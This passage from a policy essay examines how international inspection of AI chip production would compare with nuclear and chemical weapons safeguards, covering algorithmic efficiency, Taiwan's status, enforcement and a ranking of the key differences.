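The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades. No such figure for chips would stay valid for long, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ansari describes several methods. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model, typically for less than 1 per cent of the computing used in its original training. A finished model can also perform better if it does more computing on each question.

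Suppose a dangerous project needs 10,000 accelerators today and better methods halve that requirement every year. After three years it would need 1,250. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,250 accelerators were missing from a register of 10.08 million, inspectors would have to check about 18,600 at random, compared with about 2,320 if 10,000 were missing.

Better methods would also offset the ageing of hidden chips. If a state hid 100,000 accelerators and a quarter of those still working failed each year, about 32,000 would work after four years. A project that needed 100,000 at the start would by then need only 6,250, so the surviving chips would be enough for five such projects.

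AI developers could also come to depend less on specialised chips. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that checks focused on AI chips would lose their value if developers could break the rules using thousands of consumer devices. Belfield also says that large gains in algorithms or distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

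Governments could respond by lowering the limits as methods improve. The count of chips would stay accurate, even though each chip could do more. But Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to stop small dangerous systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Governments would also have to act quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than twenty years to first change its schedules.

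How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Production checks will become less useful every year if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability. They may stay useful for longer if the aim is to give warning of the very largest projects, because leading developers can apply better methods to more chips. Belfield expected the largest training runs to need tens of millions of H100-class chips by 2030 if past trends continued, and a state could hardly take that many from a declared plant without being noticed.

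### Taiwan and other hosts

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and most governments do not recognise as a state. A three-way agreement still lets the IAEA inspect nuclear sites there, but the OPCW does not inspect Taiwanese chemical plants because Taiwan is not a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

An AI agreement could not leave that gap open. The IAEA's solution would also be harder to use, because China would be one of the main parties and would want its own assurance about TSMC's output. Beijing would object if Taiwan signed as a state, and Taipei would object if Beijing signed on its behalf. Taiwan might accept a separate arrangement with the inspectorate but refuse Chinese inspectors, just as states can reject individual inspectors under nuclear safeguards. China would then have to trust inspectors from other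 countries and sealed instruments.

The other countries that host chip plants are powerful or have powerful allies. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the IAEA and the OPCW can investigate and report but depend on governments to enforce the rules. The United States badly weakened the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by leaving it in 2018. Russia supported Syria in the Security Council, where other states could not get tougher penalties approved. Enforcement would be harder still for chip plants, because the suspected violator could be one of the states with a veto. The states with a veto also choose which of their own nuclear plants the IAEA may inspect.

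Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. The same rule could apply when a plant's wafer and processor accounts don't match. Governments would then find it harder to ignore a discrepancy for diplomatic reasons, but the host country could still refuse to admit inspectors.

The concentration of advanced chip production among a few suppliers gives an agreement some leverage that nuclear inspectors lack. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if they accepted international checks on their AI development. A country that refused would have trouble buying elsewhere. This leverage works on importers but not on the states that host the plants. Ansari expects importing countries to resent the power this would give the United States in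 particular.

### Ranking the differences

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each difference would change the intensity of inspection, its cost or the risk of evasion.

| Rank | Difference | Main effect | Does it favour chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Powerful hosts and Taiwan's status | Evasion: inspectors may never get in, or may have to leave | No, apart from leverage over importers |
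| 2 | Difficulty of hiding a plant | Evasion: secret production is harder | Yes, for now |
| 3 | Better algorithms | Intensity: inspectors must detect smaller losses each year | No |
| 4 | Existing stock | Cost: inspectors must also cover data centres | Not at first, but increasingly as old chips wear out |
| 5 | Ordinary chips from the same plants | Cost: more access and more secrets to protect | No |
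| 6 | Large lawful output | Intensity: every chip needs an entry in a register | Partly, because inspectors can count chips exactly |
| 7 | Lack of physical traces | Evasion: little evidence remains after chips leave | No |

Politics ranks first because no accounting method helps inspectors who cannot enter the plant. The difficulty of hiding a plant ranks above better algorithms because a count at declared plants is of little use if a state can make chips elsewhere. Ordinary chips and lawful output rank lower because enrichment plants present similar problems, which inspectors have learned to manage at some expense. The lack of traces ranks last because serial numbers and records can replace much of the missing evidence if inspectors are present when the plant makes the chips.

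The second and third places could change within a few years. If Chinese lithography machines became plentiful and dangerous projects needed fewer chips, a small secret production line would be easier to equip and more useful to its owner, and chips would lose their main advantage over uranium for verification.
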